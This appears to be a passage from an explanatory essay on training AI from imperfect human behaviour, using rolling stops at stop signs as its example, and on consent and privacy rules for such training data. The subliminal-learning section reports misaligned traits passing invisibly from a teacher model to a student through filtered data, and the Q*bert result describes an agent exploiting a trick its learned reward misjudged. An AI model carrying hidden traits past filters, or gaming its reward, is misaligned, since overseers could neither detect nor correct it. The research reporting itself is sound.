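P(a | s, i) = ρ × π*(a | s) + (1 − ρ) / n

Here ρ is person i's skill in situation s, from 0 to 1, and n is the number of possible actions. Training adjusts the policy and the estimates of everyone's skill together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. People whose actions fit the policy get higher skill estimates, and their recordings then influence the policy more.

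Beliaev and colleagues tested this on recordings of six people using a robot arm to put a square nut on a rod. Two were good at it, two were adequate and two were poor. Averaged over seven combinations of these people, the method succeeded 66.4% of the time, compared with 61.6% for a strong form of plain imitation. But when trained on all six people at once, both methods succeeded 78% of the time. In a simulation, the method also combined the strengths of three artificial demonstrators, each of which was expert at one task and acted almost entirely at random on the other two. The best demonstrator scored 0.44 out of 1 on average, while the learned policy scored 0.70.

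The equation treats mistakes as random, so it can't represent one that most people make in the same way, such as a rolling stop. Suppose one driver rolls through 90% of empty junctions and another rolls through 60%. If the best policy were always to roll, skills of 0.8 and 0.2 would explain their behaviour exactly. The method would rate the more careful driver as less skilled because her choices look closer to random.

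Engineers could instead estimate one overall skill level for each driver, as Beliaev and colleagues did in most of their experiments. This would help only if people who drive well in other ways also stop more often. Engineers would also need to know which clips came from the same driver, and Tesla says its clips don't reveal this.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) allows for people who are biased as well as erratic. Its method infers a shared goal, r, and assumes that person i acts on r + εᵢ, where εᵢ is a personal bias. In a gridworld, the policies it learned did 30.3% better on average than those from standard inverse reinforcement learning. However, the researchers drew each demonstrator's biases at random around zero, so different people's biases tended to cancel out.

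A habit that everybody shares doesn't cancel out. Suppose three drivers act as though rolling were worth 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4 points more than stopping, although all of them would say on reflection that it was worth 1.4 points less. The method can explain their behaviour with a shared goal that values rolling at 2.2 points more than stopping and personal biases of −0.2, 0 and 0.2. The true explanation needs biases of 3.4, 3.6 and 3.8. For larger problems, Beliaev and Pedarsani penalise large biases, because otherwise the method could explain everything by personal bias and learn no shared goal. Here that penalty favours the wrong explanation, whose biases are smaller. Beliaev and Pedarsani don't guarantee that the method finds the true goal, since several combinations of goal and bias can fit the same behaviour.

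### Learning from a ranking

If no driver in the clips comes to a full stop, giving some clips more weight won't teach the system to stop, but ranking the clips might. Suppose three drivers cross the line at a stop sign at 9, 6 and 3 mph, and somebody ranks the slower ones higher. A system that learns why they rank higher could conclude that 0 mph would be better still.

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, developed a method that works this way. A neural network gives a reward to each moment of a recording, and R is the total for the whole recording. Training adjusts the network so that it predicts the ranking, using a version of the Boltzmann formula with two options:

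P(j ranks above i) = exp(R(j)) / (exp(R(i)) + exp(R(j)))

A second system then learns to maximise this reward through reinforcement learning. Unlike standard inverse reinforcement learning, this method looks for a goal that explains why some demonstrations are better than others, so it can treat even the best of them as flawed.

Brown and colleagues tested this method on eight Atari video games. For each game, they took 12 recordings of an AI player at different stages of its training and ranked them by their true scores. The system beat the best recording in seven of the games. In Breakout, for example, the best recording scored 32 points and the system averaged 221.

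A system that goes beyond its demonstrators can also behave in ways that none of them did. In Q*bert, the system found a trick for luring an enemy off the edge of the board and repeated it for points. It scored over 32,000, compared with 800 for the best recording, but its learned reward matched the true score poorly. In Hero it scored zero, although the best recording had scored 13,235. A car that learned "slower is better" from the three clips might crawl along an empty main road, because a ranking doesn't include the reason one clip is better than another.

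The system also depends on the people who rank the demonstrations. When Brown and colleagues asked people on Mechanical Turk to compare pairs of Atari recordings, the most common answer was right for 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. The system still outperformed the demonstrations in five of the eight games. These errors came from people who couldn't always tell which player was doing better. If most raters roll through stop signs and rank a quick rolling stop above a slow full stop, their rankings will be consistent, and the system will learn the habit.

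The researchers also tried replacing raters with the assumption that a player's later recordings were better than its earlier ones. This worked well for an AI player that was still improving. It could fail for a driver who stopped carefully in the month after her driving test but has made rolling stops ever since.

*TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method for game companies, which have large collections of recordings from players of varying skill. The system ranks some of the recordings, learns a reward from the ranking and uses that reward to score the rest. It then learns from this fixed collection without practising in the game. Across 13 tasks, it scored a total of 1,052, compared with 616 for behavioural cloning.

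That total somewhat overstates the method's performance, because it uses whichever share of ranked recordings worked best on each task. But ranking only 5% of the recordings still gave a total of about 963 on the 12 simulated robot tasks, compared with 583 for cloning. On the remaining task, a 3D game, the method barely improved on cloning. Sestini and colleagues ranked the recordings by their known scores as a stand-in for human judgment, so the experiment shows that a few good rankings can improve results substantially, but not that people would supply good ones.

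### Asking people

Sometimes a system can sort behaviour into kinds but can't tell which kind is good. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, assume that every demonstrator mixes the same good and bad behaviour in different proportions. In their model, unlike that of Beliaev and colleagues, bad behaviour can follow a pattern, as a habit does. The system learns to guess which demonstrator produced each action, and because some demonstrators behave well more often than others, this helps it separate the two kinds of behaviour.

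The system can still get the labels the wrong way round and treat all the bad behaviour as good. To prevent this, an expert checks its labels for five recorded actions. If most are wrong, the system swaps every label. Checking one action worked about as well as checking five.

Pan and colleagues tested this with six simulated demonstrators, who behaved well between 10% and 90% of the time. The system sorted more than 99.9% of their actions correctly. A simulated four-legged robot that learned from the result scored 6,085, while the best rival method using the same mixed recordings scored 1,744. The expert's answer added information that was missing from the 30,000 recorded actions.

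The method worked less well when all six demonstrators behaved well only 5% to 15% of the time. The system needs a setting for the share of recordings to treat as good, and the researchers used the true average of 10%. The system's initial estimates for the four-legged robot averaged about 20%. When the researchers used that setting instead, the score fell from 5,932 to 1,757. A car company doesn't know the true share of good behaviour in its clips. If all its drivers rolled through equally often, the system would have no differences to learn from.

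People can also compare two outcomes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) treats each comparison as a constraint on the goals that could explain imperfect behaviour. Suppose saving a second is worth t points to a driver and a roll takes away c points. If rolling saves three seconds and she says she would prefer the car to stop, c must be greater than 3t. If she would prefer a roll to a stop that delayed her by 20 seconds, c must be less than 20t. Together, the two answers show that she considers a roll as bad as a delay of somewhere between 3 and 20 seconds, a range that her driving alone could not establish.

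Ratings may be easier to give than comparisons. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) trained simulated robots on ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", some from people and some simulated. Their method did at least as well as earlier methods that used ratings or comparisons. Such ratings can capture what people endorse, as long as the question is about how the system should behave.

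An expert can also correct the system while it is acting. This addresses a different weakness of imitation: a system's own mistakes can lead it into situations nobody recorded. A car that drifts towards the kerb may have been trained on few clips of drivers steering back from there, and so drift further. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) credits a 2011 paper by Ross and colleagues with showing that a system can recover from such mistakes if experts suggest actions in the situations it reaches. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, calls this approach interactive imitation.

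Corrections would help less with the rolling stop. The car already has plenty of examples of empty junctions from drivers' recordings, and an expert who rolls through stop signs herself may see nothing to correct.

People would soon tire of constant questions, so engineers might let a system ask only when it is uncertain. This can fail if the system mistakes habits for preferences. After the three rolls in the earlier example, a learner that allowed for habit was still unsure whether the driver cared about stops, so it had good reason to ask. A learner that assumed no habit was almost certain that she didn't care, so it would have little reason to ask, and each further roll would make it more confident. Engineers could reduce this risk by also asking about some clips at random.

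### When people disown most of the rolls

Even honest answers about randomly chosen clips may not be enough. In an invented example, a company has recorded 1,000 approaches to a stop sign. Drivers rolled through on 900 of them and stopped on 100. The company asks the drivers about 45 of the rolls and 5 of the stops, and they endorse 5 of the rolls and all 5 stops. The company then weights each kind of clip by the share that drivers endorsed.

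| | Rolls | Full stops |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded approaches | 900 | 100 |
| Approaches the company asks about | 45 | 5 |
| Approaches drivers endorse | 5 | 5 |
| Weight of each clip | 1/9 | 1 |
| Equivalent number of clips after weighting | 100 | 100 |

The drivers disowned eight out of every nine rolls, but a system that imitates the weighted data would still roll half the time. That is an improvement on 90%, but the system still wouldn't reliably obey stop signs. Rolls were originally nine times as common as stops, so cutting their total weight to a ninth only makes the two equal. If drivers had endorsed only one of the 45 rolls, the system would still roll on one approach in six.

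The 50 answers are also too few to give a precise estimate. With 5 endorsements out of 45, the true share of rolls that drivers endorse could plausibly be from about 5% to 24%. Across that range, the system would roll on somewhere between 30% and 68% of approaches.

The result might be better if the recordings showed why drivers endorsed some rolls. Perhaps a police officer was waving drivers through in all five cases. A system that could see the officer might learn to roll when one waves and stop otherwise. But if the endorsed rolls look like the rest, the system can only learn to roll some of the time.

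The company could instead ask the drivers directly, "What should the car do at a stop sign when the junction is empty?" If 45 out of 50 say that it should stop, the company can make it stop every time. Their answers are about the situation itself, so the number of rolling stops the company has recorded no longer matters. The company could use the answers to decide on a policy and use the clips to teach the car how to brake smoothly.

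### Putting a rule above the network

A rule could then enforce that policy. The network proposes what to do, and separate software stops the car whenever it reaches a stop sign. Suppose this software recognises 99% of stop signs and the network otherwise behaves like the drivers it learned from. The car would roll through 90% of the remaining 1%, or 0.9% of all stop signs, compared with 50% when weighting by endorsement.

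The rule adds a judgment that the recordings lack, and anybody can read it. But the engineers who write it have to anticipate exceptions, such as the police officer, and much of driving has no clear standard to write down. A rule that depends on the same cameras as the network can fail when the network does, such as when a hedge hides the sign.

Engineers can also build a rule into what the system learns, as with the penalty for rolling when they add reinforcement learning to imitation. Brown and colleagues trained simulated robots to run using a reward learned from rankings, plus a standard penalty for using too much force in the joints. Robots trained on the penalty alone never learned to move forward, so the penalty could limit how a robot ran, but the goal of running had to come from the demonstrations.

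*SPLASH!* (2025), which extends learning from rankings to a simulated game of capture the flag, also adds a judgment that acting is better than doing nothing. Its training data ranks examples in which the players do nothing below examples in which they act at random, so the learned reward favours action. That judgment is sensible in capture the flag, but at a stop sign it would count against the correct behaviour, which is to stand still for a moment.

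### Filtering and what it can miss

The simplest method is to delete the bad clips before training, as Tesla's labellers are supposed to do. If the company in the invented example deleted all 900 rolls, only the 100 stops would remain, and the car would always stop. Filtering therefore works well if somebody has decided that rolls are bad and can find them all. Missing a few clips matters more than one might expect. A filter that catches 95% of the rolls leaves 45 of them beside the 100 stops, so the car rolls 31% of the time. A filter that catches 99% leaves 9, and the car rolls 8% of the time.

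A filter can also remove only what it can detect. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that an AI model can pass on a trait through data with no visible trace of it. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't in a strict number format, then trained a "student" model on the rest. The student became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

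More worrying traits also passed from teacher to student. Students that learned from a teacher prone to harmful answers began to give such answers themselves, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. This also happened when the teacher wrote out its reasoning on maths problems and the researchers kept only correct and harmless reasoning. Neither AI models searching the data nor the researchers reading many examples could reliably find signs of the hidden traits.

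The effect depended on the student and teacher sharing a *base model*, the model from which each was further trained. Number sequences from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano passed on its preference to a student based on the same model, but not to one based on Qwen2.5, a model from another company. This suggests that the traits were carried by patterns specific to one base model rather than by a hidden meaning that any model could pick up.

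Cloud and colleagues also prove that one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, if both started from the same point. A simplified version shows why. Let d be the small difference between the teacher's adjustable numbers and the student's, and let g be how strongly each number affects some output. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g · d, the sum of the products of their matching entries. A training step of size η moves the student's numbers by:

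step = η × (g · d) × g

For example, suppose a model has two adjustable numbers, d is (1, 2) and g is (1, 1). Then g · d is 3, and a step with η = 0.1 raises both of the student's numbers by 0.3. If the second number also affects the model's preference for owls, the student has moved towards the teacher's preference even though it was trained only to copy the teacher's output. The step can't move the student away from the teacher overall, because the step's dot product with d is η × (g · d)², which is never negative. If the student starts from a different point, d is no longer small and the argument fails.

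The work had appeared in Nature by April 2026, according to an editor's note on Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*. In the article, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects that the filters may have missed some meaningful references to the traits. Cloud replies that even the model that wrote the numbers can't identify which ones carry a trait any better than chance. Traits also failed to pass between different base models, which counts against Hickok's explanation because a student with any base model could have learned from a meaningful reference.

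Nobody has shown this effect with human teachers. Every teacher in these experiments was an AI model, and a human driver has no base model in common with the car's AI. Filtered clips could still carry traces of a driver's character, for instance if people who roll through stop signs also brake late. But those traces would be ordinary patterns in her driving, which engineers could look for.

The finding could matter when one network learns from another. Suppose a company trains a network on unfiltered driving, has it generate new examples, deletes every rolling stop from them and trains a second network on the rest. If both networks started from the same base model, the second might pick up the habit anyway. Nobody has tested this with driving habits, but the experiments suggest starting the second network from a different base model as a precaution.

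## Changing how the data is collected

Starting from a different base model may keep a hidden trait out of a network, but the driver still doesn't know she is teaching it. A company could tell her, either by saying only that it keeps recordings or by showing her what the system has concluded from them and letting her correct it.

### Privacy notices

At a minimum, a company can publish a privacy notice describing the data it collects and how it uses that data. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read 28 privacy documents, mostly as they stood in May 2025, to find out how six American companies treat people's conversations with chatbots. Six of the documents were OpenAI's main privacy policy, an addendum and four help pages. Nearly every company described some of its practices only in secondary documents like these addenda and help pages. Most companies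 email customers about substantial changes to the main policy, but not about changes to the secondary documents.

Few customers would go to this much trouble. King and colleagues cite research finding that people rarely read privacy policies and would need hundreds of hours to do so.

Someone who did read them would learn that her conversations train a system, but not which of her actions count as feedback. OpenAI writes in *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated on 13 March 2026, that ChatGPT improves through "further training on the conversations people have with it". A reader can't tell from this whether OpenAI treats a rephrased question as a complaint, or a thank-you as praise.

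A company could publish a more useful notice by listing the reactions its engineers label as approval or disapproval. It couldn't report what each message taught the model, because isolating the effect of one piece of training data is practically impossible, as King and colleagues point out. The drawback of a list is that some users would start choosing their reactions with the training in mind, as listeners did when researchers told them that a music player learned from "likes".

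### Opt-outs

With an opt-out, a company trains on people's data unless they object. King and colleagues conclude that all six companies trained on chats by default once Anthropic changed its policy in 2025. Their evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose privacy policy didn't mention AI training. They relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot, in which Amazon said it might keep people's interactions to improve its services, "including AI models".

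The default matters because most people never change it, especially if the setting has no visible effect. OpenAI labels its switch "Improve the model for everyone", which King and colleagues see as an attempt to make people feel guilty about refusing. The label describes the purpose of training fairly, but it doesn't mention that users might teach the model something they wouldn't want everyone else to get.

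The main companies' own pages have more recent information. They include Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, and an undated Microsoft Q&A about its Copilot chatbot. The table's information on Meta and Amazon comes from King and colleagues.

| Company | Trains on ordinary users' chats? | What a user can do | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, unless the user opts out | Keep new conversations out of training | March 2026 |
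| Google | Yes, while a setting called Keep Activity is on | Keep future chats out, unless she sends feedback | June and August 2026 |
| Anthropic | Yes, if the user allows it | Keep new and stored chats out of future training | July 2026 |
| Microsoft | Yes, unless the user opts out | Keep future conversations out of training | Undated |
| Meta | Yes | No clear way to opt out | May 2025 |
| Amazon | Apparently | Not specified | May 2025 |

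In March 2025, Google wrote that an earlier version of its setting, Gemini Apps Activity, was on by default for adults.

Microsoft also trains on people's Bing searches, their use of its news site MSN and their reactions to its advertisements. People who click on an advertisement are probably even less aware that they are teaching an AI system than people who talk to a chatbot. Microsoft leaves out users under 18, people who haven't signed in to Copilot, and everyone in six countries, including Brazil and South Korea.

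### Opt-ins

An opt-in reverses the default, so a company trains only on data from people who have agreed to it. Businesses usually get this treatment already. For example, OpenAI doesn't train on its business customers' data unless they choose to share it. King and colleagues object that companies protect businesses by default while ordinary users have to ask for the same protection, and they want lawmakers to require opt-ins for everybody.

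Some companies also use opt-ins for particular kinds of data. Google uses recordings of people's voices, and the video they share with its Gemini Live feature, to improve its services only if they consent, and they can later withdraw that consent. According to King and colleagues, Google also trained on data from users aged 13 to 18 only if they opted in.

Anthropic moved in the other direction. It used to train only on chats from people who had switched training on. Under a policy that took effect on 8 October 2025, it may use chats, in its words, "if you choose to allow us to". *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes this as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic can train on chats unless the user disables the setting. King and colleagues describe it the same way. Their descriptions differ from Anthropic's over whether somebody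 who leaves the setting alone has made a choice.

Saying yes doesn't require understanding, either. Most participants in Treiman and colleagues' opt-in experiment skipped the explanation of the training.

Asking for permission also changes what a system learns, because the people who answer may not be typical. Suppose a company records 1,000 drivers, who all pass the same number of empty junctions. The 200 careful drivers make a full stop 80% of the time and the other 800 do so 10% of the time, so the recordings show full stops 24% of the time. Suppose also that careful drivers pay more attention to their settings. If half of them opt out, along with a tenth of the others, the share of full stops falls to 19%. If the company instead asks drivers to opt in, and 40% of the careful drivers but only 5% of the others agree, the share rises to 57%.

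Nobody's driving has changed, but a car that always takes the most likely action would roll through under the opt-out and stop under the opt-in. The opt-in could also have the opposite effect, for instance if careful drivers disliked cameras and refused. To tell which effect it had, a company would need to know who had refused, but it has agreed not to use those people's data.

### Letting people choose when to teach

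A company could also add a *teaching mode* that lets people decide when the system starts and stops learning from them. A driver might turn it on before a careful Sunday drive and leave it off on mornings when she is late. She would know which drives the system learned from, though not necessarily what it learned.

Chatbot companies offer something closer to the reverse, a way for users to stop teaching. A user can open a temporary chat, which OpenAI doesn't use to improve its models while the chat remains temporary. Google has a similar feature. With training on by default, a person teaches the system unless she remembers to open a temporary chat before the conversation begins. This works for somebody who is about to discuss her health, but it works less well for habits, as with flagging exceptions on a thermostat.

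For somebody who has turned off Keep Activity in Google's Gemini, the feedback button may be the nearest thing to a teaching mode. Her chats don't train Google's models unless she sends feedback. If she does, Google also collects her chats from the last 24 hours, including any files she uploaded and any content from connected apps. It uses all this to improve its services, and for up to three years it keeps the feedback and chats that its staff have reviewed.

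Collecting the surrounding conversation with feedback is sensible, because a complaint about a wrong answer is hard to interpret without it. But a woman who reports a bad recipe may also hand over the letter to her landlord that she drafted that morning, even though she chose to teach Google only about the recipe. A better design would let her mark which part of the conversation Google may learn from.

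A control that starts data collection also has to be hard to trigger by accident. Google warns that Gemini may switch on when it detects a noise that sounds like "Hey Google". If it responds, Google treats the recording like any other request and, depending on the person's settings, uses it to improve its AI models.

Even a well-designed teaching mode could affect the data a company collects outside it, because people in the fairness experiments kept up their new behaviour after the training ended.

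### Showing people what a system has inferred

The most informative measure is to show people what a system has concluded and let them correct it. Copilot does this for one kind of conclusion. According to Microsoft, people can see, edit or delete the details it remembers about them, such as their name, interests and goals. Memory is on by default where available, and Copilot shows a notice about it in the first few conversations and from time to time afterwards.

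This would suit the man who wanted a vegan recipe, because he could delete the preference if he started eating cheese again. But correcting Copilot's memory changes only how Copilot treats him. Training is a separate setting, and he can turn off either one independently. Microsoft could not easily offer the same display for a trained model, because the model stores what it has learned in billions of adjustable numbers rather than in an editable list.

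A car company could still show a driver a conclusion its system has drawn about her. The screen might read, "You usually roll through this junction. Should the car do the same?" She would then know which of her actions the system had learned from and what it had concluded, and she could say whether she endorses the behavior.

Her answer will help much only if engineers use it in a learner that allows for habit. Suppose that 95% of drivers who care about stop signs would say the car should stop, and that 30% of drivers who care only about time would say the same because it sounds better. In the earlier example, after three rolls, the learner that allowed for habit gave a 38% probability that she cared about stops. By Bayes' rule, her answer that the car should stop raises this to 66%. For the learner that assumed no habit, the same answer raises the probability only from 1% to 3%.

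The second learner would ask her a question and then mostly ignore her reply, because it treats her correction as one more piece of evidence to weigh against driving that it has misread. Engineers can avoid this by letting her answer decide what the car does at the junction, at least where the law allows either choice.

### What the law requires companies to tell people

None of these displays is a general legal requirement. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, requires a company that collects such data to tell people the purpose and the *legal basis*, the ground on which the law permits the processing. Under *purpose limitation*, the company may use the data only for that purpose or a compatible one. A company that records drivers to investigate crashes therefore can't simply decide later to train a driving network on the clips.

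Companies that train AI systems often rely on a legal basis other than consent, called *legitimate interest*, which doesn't require them to ask permission. In King and colleagues' study, all the companies that mentioned the GDPR relied on legitimate interest. Google relies on it when it uses chats to improve its models, but relies on consent for voice and video recordings.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explained how this applies to AI. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a company has to pass a three-part test:

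1. Its interest must be lawful, precisely stated and real. Developing a chatbot to assist users can qualify.
2. It must need the personal data, with no less intrusive way to achieve the same purpose.
3. The interests and rights of the people in the data must not outweigh its own.

The third part depends largely on what people can reasonably expect, so it is closely related to the problem of unaware teachers. The EDPB advises regulators that mentioning training in a privacy policy doesn't by itself mean people expect it. For systems that adapt to what people type, regulators may also ask whether users knew their data would adjust the system's answers, and whether it would change the service only for them or for every customer.

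The EDPB also cites a 2023 judgment against Meta, in which the EU's highest court accepted that improving a product could be a legitimate interest. But the court doubted that this interest could outweigh the user's, since Meta's data collection was extensive and users couldn't reasonably expect it.

A company could answer all of these demanding questions well without telling people what their actions teach the system. It would have to make sure a driver expects her clips to train a network, but it wouldn't have to tell her that the network learns from her rolling stops.

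The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the rules there are patchier. California requires companies to list the kinds of personal information they collect, where they get it and why they collect it. Its Training Data Transparency Act, which took effect in 2026, also requires summaries of the data used to train AI systems. King and colleagues expected little from the act, because the summaries are "high level" and the law is hard to enforce.

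The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has concentrated on broken promises. Its *AI (and other) Companies* (2024) warns that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it starts using people's data for AI training and tells them only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms or privacy policy. The FTC cites as precedent its case from two decades earlier against Gateway Learning, the maker of Hooked on Phonics. It accused the company of changing its privacy policy to share customers' data without notifying them or getting their consent.

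The warning protects people who were promised something. A company that reserved the right to train on everything from the start made no such promise, and Anthropic announced its 2025 change before it took effect.

Employees may have agreed to general monitoring long before their employer thinks of training an AI system. Biometric Update's *Meta tracks employee keystroke data for agentic AI model training* reports that Meta's staff accept monitoring of their work devices when they join. Meta did tell them what its keystroke programme was for, but ran it only in the United States. The Decoder reports that legal experts, including Valerio De Stefano of York University, told reporters such recording would probably break the GDPR in Europe.

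### People nobody asks

Each of these measures assumes that the company has some contact with the person teaching the system. It often has none with bystanders, such as a driver who rolls through a stop sign in front of somebody else's Tesla.

Chatbot companies largely leave this problem to their users. Google asks people to get permission before recording others in live conversations with Gemini, and Microsoft tells them not to share images of others without consent. Neither rule covers the most ordinary case, in which someone pastes a friend's email into a chatbot and asks how to reply. The friend wrote the email for one reader and has no setting to change. Anthropic has a separate privacy policy for people who don't use its products, but they would only think to read it if they suspected that the company had their data.

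The EDPB suggests some ways to reach such people, including media campaigns and a waiting period between collecting data and training on it, so that they have time to object. For text that companies copy from the web, it also suggests a list of people who have opted out. To join, a person would have to tell the company how to identify her on those websites. Similarly, a driver who wanted to keep her rolling stops out of Tesla's clips might first have to tell Tesla her number plate.

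Reaching everybody would also have a downside. The EDPB warns that large-scale, indiscriminate collection can make people feel watched and lead them to censor themselves. Little is lost if a driver stops properly because any passing car might be recording her. But if people stop describing their illnesses or their politics online, other people can't read those accounts and models can't learn from them.

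### Deleting a record after training

People who learn only afterwards that they have helped train an AI system may want to withdraw their data, but changing a setting usually won't do this. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, turning training off stops the company from using a person's stored chats in future training, but doesn't remove their data from training that has already started or from models already trained. Microsoft (2025) promised that opting out would exclude past, present and future conversations from training, but its later answers mention only future ones. Deleting a chat doesn't always delete every copy either. Google keeps chats for up to three years if its reviewers have read them.

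Regulators can go further: the FTC has ordered three companies that misused personal information to delete both the data and the algorithms trained on it, according to King and colleagues, though none was a large chatbot developer. The EDPB advises that European regulators can order a company to erase a training set or the model itself if milder measures aren't enough. However, if a company trained a model unlawfully but can show that it has since made the model anonymous and that running it involves no personal data, the GDPR no longer applies to running it. A network that rolls through stop signs might well meet those conditions, since that habit doesn't identify anyone.

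Even complete deletion might leave the car's behaviour unchanged. Suppose a company has a million clips of empty junctions, 90% of which show drivers rolling through, and a driver asks it to remove her 1,000 clips, all of which show her rolling. The company retrains the network from scratch without them. The share of rolls falls from 90% to 89.99%. Her privacy is better protected, but the car still rolls because thousands of other drivers taught it the same thing.
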